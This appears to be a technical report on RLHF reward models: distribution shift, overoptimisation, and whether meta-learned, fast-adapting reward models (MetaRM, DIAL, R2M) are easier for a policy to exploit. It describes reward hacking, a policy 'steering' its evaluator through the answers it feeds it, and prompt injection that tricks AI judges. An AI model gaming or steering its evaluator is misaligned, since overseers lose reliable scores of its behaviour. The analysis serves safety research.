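# Whether fast-adapting reward models are easier to exploit

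## Reward models, distribution shift and two ways to exploit an evaluator

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because people can't grade every answer a language model writes during training. Instead, people grade a sample, the reward model learns to imitate their grades, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model until its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. An evaluator is anything that scores the policy's answers, whether a reward model, a second language model acting as judge, or a human rater.

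As training changes the policy's answers, they become less like the ones the reward model learned from, and its scores become less reliable. One remedy is to update the reward model quickly on the policy's newest answers. But those answers then help determine how the reward model scores later ones, which gives the policy a way to exploit it that wouldn't exist if the reward model were fixed.

### From comparisons to a score

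Raters mostly compare answers rather than score them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. People found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. For a chatbot, the rater compares two answers to the same prompt.

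The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. To train the network, developers adjust it so that its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater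 picked B, so an unexpected choice changes the network more than an expected one.

Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, stress that comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the scores have no natural zero. After researchers retrain a reward model, a score of 5 may not mean what it did before. They therefore fix the zero point, for instance by setting the starting policy's average score to zero.

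### Training on the score

Developers then train the policy to maximise its average score minus a penalty for straying:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the policy before this stage began. The KL distance (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from the start, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In practice the algorithm penalizes each answer separately, subtracting from its reward $\tau$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*). Suppose the starting policy gave some answer one time in a thousand and the trained policy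 gives it one time in ten. The ratio is 100, its logarithm is about 4.6, and with $\tau$ at 0.05 the algorithm subtracts 0.23 from the reward. An answer that scores a full point above its rivals is still well ahead after that penalty.

The penalty is used because the reward model is trustworthy only near the answers it learned from. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give this as the main reason for the penalty in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

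### Why training leaves the reward model's data behind

Raters usually compare answers written by the starting policy, so the reward model's training data initially matches the policy's answers. Each update then makes high-scoring answers more common. Because a score is true quality plus some error, these include both good answers and answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Low average error on the rated comparisons is therefore not enough. Liu and colleagues argue that the reward model needs to be accurate on the particular answers that optimisation selects, some of which hardly occurred in the original data. This movement of the policy's outputs away from the reward model's training data is called distribution shift.

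*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may well be better, so a reward model that has learned this rule predicts raters' choices accurately. Training then lengthens the answers past the point where more words help, and the rule no longer holds for the new answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case in which a reward model had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

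Collecting more labels of the same kind does not fix this, as Ackermann and colleagues show formally. Their argument assumes that a reward model of limited size cannot match human judgment exactly, which seems safe. The reward model that best fits the starting policy's answers is then generally not the one that best fits a later policy's answers. Even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers, the later policy trains on the wrong scores.

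*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of fifteen versions of a production chatbot, gives unusually direct measurements of the size of the effect. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted raters' choices with 72.5% accuracy on its own latest batch, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy was between 55.8% and 57.5% on batches from the following three months. On a harder set of interactive chats, it fell from 60.8% to roughly 50%. Some of the drop probably comes from changes in users and prompts, which the figures cannot separate from changes in the policy.

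Distribution shift does not always do damage, either. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives a clear example. It followed a policy of 1.7 billion parameters through 100 training steps on questions with known answers, and checked the reward on all 25,600 samples. The reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and the gap did not widen as the policy changed. However, a hundred steps is a short run, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which left the algorithm little to learn from.

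### Proxy scores, gold scores and overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the evaluator's score while true quality falls. Detecting it requires a measure of true quality, and asking people at every step costs too much. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its output, the gold score, as the truth within the experiment. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of those labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies on the smaller models, whose output is the proxy score.

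As KL distance grows, the proxy score keeps climbing. The gold score climbs with it at first, flattens, and turns down. For reinforcement learning, the gold curve fits

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance, $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly that gain erodes. A little calculus puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and the return to the starting score at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. The best policy therefore appears at about 37% of the distance at which training has undone all its own benefit, and a developer who watches only the proxy score gets no sign of either point. Larger reward models have a smaller $\beta$, so they hold out longer.

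The fall also occurs with human raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that enough optimisation left the reward model anti-correlated with people's preferences. Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-score experiment with openly available models, flipping 25% of the labels in some runs to match how often human raters disagree. They again found overoptimisation when they trained on a single reward model. Overoptimisation also occurs in deployment. The reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 of the *CharacterFlywheel* chatbot above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but in a live test the chatbot's engagement depth, a measure of how much active users used it, fell by 2.9%. The reward model failed to predict engagement, which is itself only a stand-in for what users value.

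The KL penalty is a crude defence against such exploitation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. With a single reward model and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and that penalty significantly reduced performance.

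Human raters also sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want. An experiment that treats the gold model's score as the truth cannot be used to detect that mistake.

### Static exploitation and steering

Static exploitation means finding outputs that the current evaluator scores too highly. For example, a spammer might learn that a mail filter misses the word "free" when it contains a digit, and spell it that way in every message. Steering means changing how the evaluator will score outputs later. The spammer might open a few hundred accounts, send mailings to them, and click "not spam" on each one until the filter's next update lets the mailings through to everyone.

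Unlike the spammer, an ordinary training algorithm has no plan or intent, but it can still steer an evaluator because the answers it favours become the evaluator's future data.

The proxy and gold curves measure only static exploitation. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, because they considered their models too weak to do this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses one category, "evaluator-level exploitation", for both the loop in which policy and evaluator adapt to each other and prompt injection, where an answer contains text that tricks an AI judge into approving it. But steering requires the evaluator to change, and injected text that fools a frozen judge has no effect on how that judge scores later answers, so it is static exploitation.

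Nothing can steer a frozen evaluator, but its errors stay fixed throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the beginning, a Pong-playing policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played very long rallies that repeated the same moves. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three of nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the true game score collapsed. When the reward model kept learning alongside the agent, the true score sometimes dipped, but the exploit did not last because the reward model soon learned from new labels that the behavior was bad.

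### Speed, memory and the source of labels

In those Atari games, the reward models that kept learning had other advantages besides fast updating. They received new labels on the behaviour that was going wrong, and in most runs those labels came from a program that read the true game score and that no agent could mislead. "Adaptation" covers three properties that tend to occur together but can vary separately: how fast the reward model updates, whether it gets labels on the agent's current behaviour, and whether the agent can mislead the source of those labels.

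Update speed is how much the evaluator's scores change in response to a given amount of new policy output. An evaluator can be fast because it updates often or because each update changes its scores a lot. The MetaRM method uses meta-learning (techniques for learning how to adapt) to realign the reward model with the policy's shifted outputs, so that it can still distinguish better answers from worse ones.

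Retention is how much old data stays in each update. At each update, *CharacterFlywheel* retrained its reward model on every batch collected by then, and the December 2024 model scored 74.2% on both the December and September batches. If that model had been trained only on December's data, nothing in its training would have kept it consistent with September's judgments.

Labels for new outputs can come from people or from an AI judge. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of openly released language models, human annotators compared outputs from successively updated models, supplying over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. An AI judge is cheaper, but Liu and colleagues warn that its biases and its own trouble with distribution shift enter the training target. *CharacterFlywheel* also tried signals from users, such as whether they continued the conversation within ten minutes. The chatbot's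 own replies plainly affect these signals. Ackermann and colleagues used no new labels. Instead, they gave more weight to old comparisons between outputs that the current policy is more likely to write.

| Reward model | Update speed | Old data kept | New labels from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues, frozen | none | all | nobody |
| Christiano and colleagues | continuous, alongside training | all comparisons so far | human raters, or a program reading the true reward |
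| *CharacterFlywheel* | roughly monthly | all batches so far | human annotators |
| Ackermann and colleagues | every 100,000 training samples | all, reweighted | nobody |

Even a comparison that varies only retraining speed can mislead about whether slow evaluators are safer. Ackermann and colleagues tried several retraining intervals and got the best gold scores from the longest. But each retraining also reset a helper network that estimates the reward to expect, and they suspect that frequent resets lowered scores by leaving this network inaccurate for much of the run.

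A reward model that adapts faster should shorten the life of any static exploit, provided the new labels are sound. But each batch of outputs should also move it further, which makes it easier to steer. The formula that Gao and colleagues derive for repeated retraining predicts a benefit but has no term for steering. Because the two effects oppose each other, only a controlled comparison can show which is larger. Such a comparison would train the same policy against each of two evaluators that keep the same old data and get new labels from the same source, but differ in how fast they respond to the policy's outputs. It would then measure whether the faster evaluator ends up with the wider gap between its own score and the gold score.

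## How a reward model is trained to adapt quickly

Larger updates make a reward model adapt faster, but a large update on a few examples also fits their accidental features. Meta-learning instead changes the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that the model starts from. Developers train the model on many small learning problems, called tasks, until it can learn a new task from a few examples in one or two updates.

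### The two loops of MAML

The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes it as training a model "to be easy to fine-tune". MAML works with any model that learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce a penalty, called the loss. Each task has a support set of examples that the model adapts to and a query set used to test the adapted model.

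Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply MAML to reward models and write the two loops much like this. The inner loop starts from shared parameters $\theta$ and takes a step on task $i$:

$$\theta_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta;\ \text{support set}_i)$$

The outer loop measures how well the adapted parameters $\theta_i$ do on the query sets, and changes the shared starting point accordingly:

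$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i;\ \text{query set}_i)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$, $\nabla$ is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The outer loop trains $\theta$ only for how well it performs after adaptation.

A model with one parameter shows the difference this makes. Let task A have the loss $\theta^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and task B the steeper loss $9(\theta-10)^2/2$, which is lowest at 10. Ordinary training on the sum of the two losses settles at 9, while MAML with an inner step size of 0.1 settles at 1. From 1, one step on task A moves the parameter to 0.9 and one step on task B moves it to 9.1, for a total loss of 4.05. From 9, one step on task A reaches only 8.1, and the total loss after one step on each task is 32.85. MAML settles near A's minimum because a single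 step removes nearly all the error on B.

The exact outer gradient takes a lot of computation because it requires tracing how each change in $\theta$ alters the inner step. First-order MAML avoids this by taking the gradient at the adapted parameters and treating $\theta_i$ as if it moved one-for-one with $\theta$, as *Task Vector Descent* (2026) explains. This approximation introduces a bias that *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes as irreducible. In the one-parameter example, first-order MAML settles at 5, with a total loss of 11.25 after adaptation.

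A model that adapts easily may still fail on tasks unlike those it was trained on, which researchers call meta-overfitting. Anyone who can choose the support set, the examples the model adapts to, can also influence how it adapts.

### MetaRM

In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapted the two-loop idea to distribution shift. They sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and found that the gaps between the two scores shrank as the policy trained. They interpreted this as the reward model losing its ability to tell answers apart, but the answers may instead have become more alike. New human comparisons would show which explanation is right, but MetaRM uses none.

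Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of old human comparisons, and a batch of unlabelled answers that the current policy wrote, with several answers to each prompt.
2. Compute the difference loss $J$, which measures how far apart the reward model's scores for those unlabelled answers are.
3. Move the parameters a step *up* the gradient of $J$, to a temporary position $\theta' = \theta + \eta \nabla J(\theta)$.
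4. Compute the ordinary preference loss $L$ on the old human comparisons at $\theta'$, and take its gradient there.
5. Return to the original $\theta$ and apply that gradient: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta')$.

The unlabelled answers take the place of MAML's support set, and the old comparisons take the place of the query set. For $k$ answers $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to a prompt $x$, the difference loss is

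$$J = \frac{2}{k^2} \sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r(x,s_i) - r(x,s_j)|\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ from the Bradley-Terry formula. Despite its name, MetaRM tries to raise this "loss". The vertical bars discard the sign of each gap, so $J$ is the same whichever answer scores higher.

### An example with correctness and length

Suppose a reward model has two parameters, a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.6 on length. The policy writes a short correct answer (correctness 1, length 0) and a long wrong one (correctness 0, length 2). The correct answer scores 1.0 and the wrong one scores 1.2, so the wrong answer leads by 0.2.

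The quickest way to raise $J$ is to extend the lead of whichever answer is already ahead. With $\eta = 1$, the temporary step lowers the correctness weight to 0.88 and raises the length weight to 0.85, and the wrong answer's lead grows to 0.82. If the length weight had started at 0.4, the correct answer would have led by 0.2, and the same procedure would have extended that lead to 0.82, because $J$ does not depend on which answer is correct.

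The old labels determine which way each comparison pushes the model's weights. Suppose there are two old comparisons. In the first, a rater chose a correct answer over a wrong answer that was one unit longer. In the second, a rater chose the longer of two correct answers that differed by one unit. The first comparison always pushes the correctness weight up and the length weight down, and the second always pushes the length weight up. The current weights affect only the strength of each push, which equals the probability the model gives to the rater making the opposite choice. The strengths are 0.40 and 0.35 at the original weights, and 0.49 and 0.30 at the temporary weights.

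MetaRM applies the new strengths to the original weights. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights become 1.49 for correctness and 0.41 for length. The correct answer now leads by 0.68, compared with 0.30 after ordinary training on the same two comparisons. In this case, the policy's answers helped by changing how much each old comparison counted.

MetaRM doesn't always help. When the length weight starts at 0.4, the correct answer is already ahead. Ordinary training extends its lead to 0.46, while MetaRM cuts it to 0.10. In both cases MetaRM works against the gap that the temporary step had just widened, because the old comparisons that this step contradicts have a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

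### Checking the derivation

Dou and colleagues explain their method differently. They approximate the preference loss at the temporary parameters as

$$L(\theta') \approx L(\theta) + \eta\, \nabla L(\theta) \cdot \nabla J(\theta)$$

The last term is a dot product, which is positive when two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. According to the paper, the dot product is larger when lowering $L$ on a comparison and raising $J$ require similar changes, and the reward model then learns more from that comparison.

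The paper's claim has the wrong sign. Lowering $L$ means moving against its gradient, so a comparison that agrees with raising $J$ has a negative dot product. Its loss is already lower at the temporary parameters, so it usually has less effect on the update. In the example above, the comparison that favoured length agreed with the step up $J$, and its strength fell from 0.35 to 0.30. As written, the algorithm gives extra weight to old judgments that a wider spread of scores would violate. This is arguably a better property than the one the paper claims, because the old labels then restrain the widening of scores.

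The approximation also omits a term from the gradient of the dot product. The full gradient has one term for how $\nabla L$ changes with the parameters and one for how $\nabla J$ does, but MetaRM's first-order update contains only the term for $\nabla L$. The omission is hard to see in the derivation, which treats the matrix that links $\theta'$ to $\theta$ as a constant, although it varies with $\theta$.

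Dropping a term like this does limited harm in ordinary MAML. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) expands the updates and finds that they contain the ordinary training gradient plus a term that aligns gradients from different batches of the same task. The first-order version keeps half of that second term on average, because the batches are interchangeable. This argument doesn't carry over to MetaRM, where $J$ and $L$ are different functions of different data.

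A MAML model adapts before it makes predictions, but the MetaRM algorithm returns the original parameters. Its reward model is therefore trained to fit human judgments after a step up $J$ that it never takes when it scores the policy. In a linear model like the one in the example, this should leave the scores closer together than ordinary training would. Dou and colleagues measured the opposite in their much larger network. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score gaps from an ordinary reward model clustered below 0.2, and those from MetaRM were more dispersed. Both results can be true, because a deep network's loss doesn't have the simple bowl shape that the linear argument needs. However, the paper's derivation doesn't explain the measurement.

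### What happened over several rounds

Dou and colleagues used Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters for both the policy and the reward model. They took 161,000 human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset for dialogue, and used comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts for summarisation. In each round they trained a new reward model on the same human comparisons, together with unlabelled answers from the latest policy. They then trained the policy against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

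After each round, human judges compared the policy's answers to 100 test prompts with those of the supervised model it had started from, without knowing which model had written which. GPT-4 judged the answers too. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the MetaRM policy won, with the human figure before GPT-4's. Most of the other results were ties in dialogue and losses in summarisation.

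| Round | Harmless dialogue | Helpful dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 / 44 | 44 / 39 | 54 / 51 |
| 2 | 63 / 65 | 65 / 62 | 57 / 55 |
| 3 | 72 / 69 | 69 / 73 | 63 / 67 |
| 4 | 68 / 64 | 65 / 67 | 77 / 78 |
| 5 | – | – | 69 / 72 |

Performance peaked in round three for dialogue and round four for summarisation. With 100 prompts, chance alone can shift a win rate by four or five points, so a single decline is weak evidence of a real drop. But all six series fell by 4 to 8 points after their peaks. On helpful dialogue, the share of prompts where human judges preferred the starting model rose from 2% to 12%.

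On the dialogue data, the reward kept rising during round four. Dou and colleagues concede that the reward may be unreliable in later rounds, and that they still need people or GPT-4 to know when to stop. The rising reward and falling win rates look like overoptimisation, but the evidence is weak because the researchers measured quality only at the end of each round, and each round had a different reward model.

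The gains are also hard to attribute. Human judges preferred MetaRM's best round to ordinary PPO by 54% to 27% on summaries and by 67% to 5% on helpful dialogue. But MetaRM had three or four rounds of training, and the ordinary PPO baseline apparently had one. A fairer control would have used the same number of rounds without the step up $J$. MetaRM matched ordinary training in accuracy on held-out human comparisons, but those contain old answers. For the policy's new answers, the paper reports the spread of scores, which can grow without the ranking improving.

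MetaRM learns which response is better only from the old labels, so errors in those labels matter. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report from an overlapping team, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their outputs. On about a quarter of the comparisons, the average disagreed with the human label, even though the models had trained on that label. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the data with the most suspect labels did worse than chance. MetaRM can't distinguish a mislabelled comparison from one that the step up $J$ has caused the model to misrank, and both strongly affect the update.

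### How much the policy can influence MetaRM

The policy influences the reward model through the unlabelled answers that enter $J$. In the two-weight example, this influence is limited because each old comparison pushes the weights in a fixed direction, with a strength between 0 and 1. If every old comparison favoured a correct answer over an incorrect one of equal length, no choice of new answers could lower the correctness weight. This guarantee does not hold for a neural network, because the step to $\theta'$ also changes the features that the network computes from the old answers, which changes the direction of each push.

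Dou and colleagues optimised policies against MetaRM, so their win rates are an indirect test of static exploitation. But they did not compare the reward with a gold score during training, as Gao and colleagues had. They also did not test steering, for example by choosing unlabelled answers that would push the reward model towards a particular error.

### Adapting to a user

The design closest to standard MAML is Meta Reward Modeling, from Cai and colleagues. It treats each user as a task. A user's reward is a weighted sum of shared base functions:

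$$r_{\text{user}}(x,y) = \sum_{m=1}^{K} w_m\, \phi_m(x,y)$$

The inner loop adjusts only the weights $w_m$, in one step, using a few of one user's comparisons. The outer loop improves the shared starting weights and the base functions. Two base functions were enough, so adapting to a new user means changing two numbers.

On PRISM, a dataset of 1,287 users with about six conversations each, the method predicted new users' choices with 64.9% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for a single shared reward model. On a set of Reddit summaries, where each new user supplied 50 comparisons, the figures were 69.0% and 67.8%. The gains are small, but the starting point matters. When Cai and colleagues trained each user's weights separately on PRISM, without meta-learning, accuracy fell to 63.1%, which is worse than with no personalisation.

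A user who gives misleading comparisons changes their own reward function, but only to another combination of the base functions. The policy can affect the score indirectly if it writes the answers that the user compares. Users whose comparisons are used in meta-training can also affect everyone's starting point. The outer loop gives more weight to users whose choices the adapted model still predicts badly, to avoid neglecting people with unusual tastes. A user who answered at random or in bad faith could look just like someone with unusual tastes, and so gain extra influence over that starting point.

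Cai and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted users' choices and trained no policy on the resulting rewards, so they tested neither channel. But they warn that personalisation can make reward hacking worse, because a reward function based on a small amount of narrow feedback is more likely to be wrong in ways a policy can exploit.

### Adapting to unlabelled answers

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, which, like MetaRM, uses old labelled comparisons and new unlabelled answers. DIAL tries to make the network's internal representations of the new answers resemble those of the old ones, whereas MetaRM tries to spread out the new answers' scores.

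A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. One added component, the reward head, turns the embedding into a score and is trained on the old comparisons. Another, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the embeddings of old and new answers, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. Training alternates between improving the critic and changing the embeddings to shrink the estimated distance. If the two sets overlap, a rule that separates good old answers from bad ones should also work on the new answers.

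Wu and Choudhury prove that error on the new answers is at most the error on the old ones plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers. DIAL instead shrinks the distance between the answers' embeddings, which can match for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, the labelled task is to find the vegetable in a list of fruit, and the new task is to find the fruit in a list of vegetables. A network could align the embeddings of fruit with those of vegetables and still have learned only the rule "not fruit", which is wrong every time on the new task. They list this as a limitation and suggest using more varied unlabelled data.

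Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on a changing policy, which is the closest any of these four designs comes to a gold-score experiment. The task used 227 training prompts, some harmful and some that only sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. A larger language model judged whether the policy correctly complied or refused, and this judgment served as the true reward. After each pass of PPO, the policy wrote one new answer per prompt, and DIAL adapted the reward model to those answers. Over three repeated runs, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model, and the final policies did better on held-out prompts. The DIAL runs also used a decaying learning rate, which Wu and Choudhury say did not help the baseline.

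In this small experiment, adaptation without new labels improved true performance over 20 passes. The policy can influence the reward model through the answers that DIAL pulls towards the old data, but the experiment didn't test this influence. It could matter if the policy's answers all became bad in the same way. Perfectly matched embeddings would give the new answers the same distribution of scores as the old ones, so some bad answers would score as well as the old winners. DIAL gives the matching loss a small weight, 0.01, which should limit the effect.

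When the old and new tasks differ a lot, unlabelled data can't replace labels. In another test, Wu and Choudhury trained on short fragments of student arguments and scored whole essays. DIAL's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human grades, compared with 0.86 for a reward model trained on labelled essays.

### Adapting to the policy's hidden states

R2M, the design in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, connects the reward model to the policy in two ways. One is through the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors that a language model computes as it processes text. An ordinary reward model scores an answer from its words alone. R2M also takes in the policy's last-layer hidden states for that answer and blends what it extracts from them with its own representation before it computes the score. The weight on the policy-derived part starts at zero and rises to 30% or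 40% by the end of training.

R2M also adapts through its training data. After every policy update, it takes a group of answers to the same prompt (eight in the dialogue experiments), labels the highest-scoring answer the winner and the lowest-scoring the loser, and trains on that pair as if a person had judged it. Most of the reward model stays frozen, and only the scoring head and the component that reads the hidden states change.

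In the correctness-and-length example, the long wrong answer scores 1.2 and the short correct one 1.0, so R2M's rule labels the wrong answer the winner. One training step of size 0.1 on that pair widens its lead from 0.2 to 0.43. MetaRM takes a similar step but discards it after computing the gradient on human comparisons. R2M keeps the step, and its loss contains no human comparisons that could counteract it.

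Another loss term makes one answer stand out more from the rest of its group. The paper argues that this can't create artificial distinctions, because random errors in the scores cancel out over many groups. Random errors do cancel, but a consistent tendency to overrate long answers wouldn't. The term also rescales each group's scores to a standard spread first, so a trivial difference has the same effect as a large one.

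The results are better than this reasoning suggests. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 chatbot benchmark from 28.4% to 34.5%. The answers also became shorter on average, so the policy wasn't simply exploiting length. The reward model's accuracy on held-out labelled comparisons rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%, although it had received no new labels. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information.

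A simpler variant, which updated the scoring head on its own labels but didn't read hidden states, had mixed results. It reached 31.0% on the same benchmark, but on summarisation it lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%. Self-labelling may not have caused that drop, since a reward model with extra training on labelled pairs did about as badly, at 67.3%.

R2M also moved policies further from their starting point, which the paper acknowledges can readily cause overoptimisation. It infers from the higher win rates that this did not happen, but it reports no gold-score curve and no attempt to steer the reward model through either channel. The hidden-state channel is unusual because a score could change while the text stays the same. The reinforcement learning algorithms in the experiments compare answers from a single version of the policy, so they don't directly reward a change in hidden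 states that leaves the text the same, though such a change can still happen as a side effect. The paper found that the policy's hidden states for one fixed answer differed markedly between training steps 60 and 240, but does not report whether that answer's score also changed.

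## How meta-learned models overfit their training tasks

Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, distinguish two forms of meta-overfitting, in which a meta-learned model fails on new tasks. In memorisation, the model's predictions don't depend on the support set, the examples it is given for each task. In learner overfitting, the model adapts to the support set, but only in ways that suit its training tasks. The two have different consequences for exploitation, because a policy can steer a reward model only through examples that affect its scores.

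### Memorisation

Yin, Tucker and colleagues identified the problem in their 2019 paper, *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. They trained models to judge an object's rotation from a picture. Each object is a task with its own arbitrary zero position, which a model can work out from a support set of 15 pictures of the object labelled with their angles. But there were only 50 training objects, and they looked different from one another, so a network can recognise the object in a new picture and use the zero position it memorised in training, without using the support set. This fails for new objects because the network hasn't learned their zero positions.

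Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(\hat{y}^*;\ \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \theta) = 0$$

Here $\hat{y}^*$ is the model's prediction, $\mathcal{D}$ the support set, $x^*$ the new input and $\theta$ the meta-learned parameters. Once the input and the parameters are known, the support set adds no information about the prediction. This is harmful when the right answer depends on the support set much more than the prediction does, but not when the input alone determines the right answer.

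On 15 new objects, with angles on a scale from 0 to 10, MAML had a mean squared error of 5.39. A conditional neural process, which summarises the support set with a network instead of taking gradient steps, had an error of 8.48. Always predicting 5 would give an error of 8.33 if the angles were evenly spread. The models that memorised had lower training error than those that adapted, so the training loss did not reveal the problem.

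Yin and colleagues also used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model had to tell 20 characters apart after seeing one example of each, and each character kept the same label throughout training. MAML classified 99.2% of the training examples correctly *before* adapting to the support set. On new characters, it classified 7.8% correctly after adapting, compared with 5% for random guessing.

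### Making the support set necessary

Memorisation is possible when one function can solve all the training tasks. If one task labels dogs 0 and cats 1, and another does the reverse, no single function can solve both, and the tasks are called mutually exclusive. The model then has to use the support set, because a picture of a dog doesn't determine its label.

Rajendran and colleagues measured the effect of shuffling labels on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs, where the model had to distinguish five classes given one example of each. With fixed labels, MAML's accuracy on new classes was 30.2%. Shuffling the labels within the same groups of classes raised it to 42.7%, and regrouping the classes as well raised it to 46.0%. Most of the gain came from making the labels unpredictable, and the rest came from a greater variety of tasks.

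When the answers are numbers, developers can instead add the same random offset to every label in a task. With four equally likely offsets, the model has to get two bits of information from the support set, because the offset can't be inferred from the new input.

Yin and colleagues' own remedy, meta-regularisation, leaves the tasks alone and penalises the information that the model stores about them. It treats the parameters as random draws from a learned distribution $q(\theta)$ and minimises

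$$\text{query loss} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,r(\theta)\big)$$

where $r(\theta)$ is a standard bell curve and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Storing the zero positions of 50 objects requires precise parameters, which move $q$ away from $r$. The penalty applies only to parameters that don't take part in adaptation, so using the support set costs nothing. It cut MAML's error on the rotation task to 2.26 and raised its accuracy on Omniglot to 83.3%. If $\beta$ is too small, the model still memorises, and if it is too large, the model can't store enough to do the task at all.

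Part of the improvement on the rotation task came from a weak baseline. Rajendran and colleagues found that the MAML baseline had too much weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large parameters. Removing the weight decay lowered the error from 5.39 to 3.74, and adding random offsets lowered it to 2.34, about as low as with meta-regularisation. They also reached 98.1% accuracy on Omniglot with fixed labels, in an easier version with five characters per task, which they credit to sufficient training data. Tasks that aren't mutually exclusive make memorisation possible, but a model may still learn to adapt.

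Later remedies change the training procedure. In *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021) reward the model for ending up with different parameters after adapting to different tasks, and report an accuracy gain of about 36% on Omniglot. In *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) found mutually exclusive tasks "effective but short-lived". Their method deletes the parameters that contribute most to the memorised answers and makes the remaining network adapt to the support set again. Doing this several times per task also gives the outer loop more varied gradients, which is meant to reduce learner overfitting.

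### Learner overfitting and task diversity

To tell the two forms apart, Rajendran and colleagues compared accuracy on training tasks before and after adaptation. Two of their runs on Mini-ImageNet with fixed labels differed only in the random seed. In one, accuracy was already high before the model had used the support set. In the other, adaptation clearly raised accuracy, but the model still did badly on new classes.

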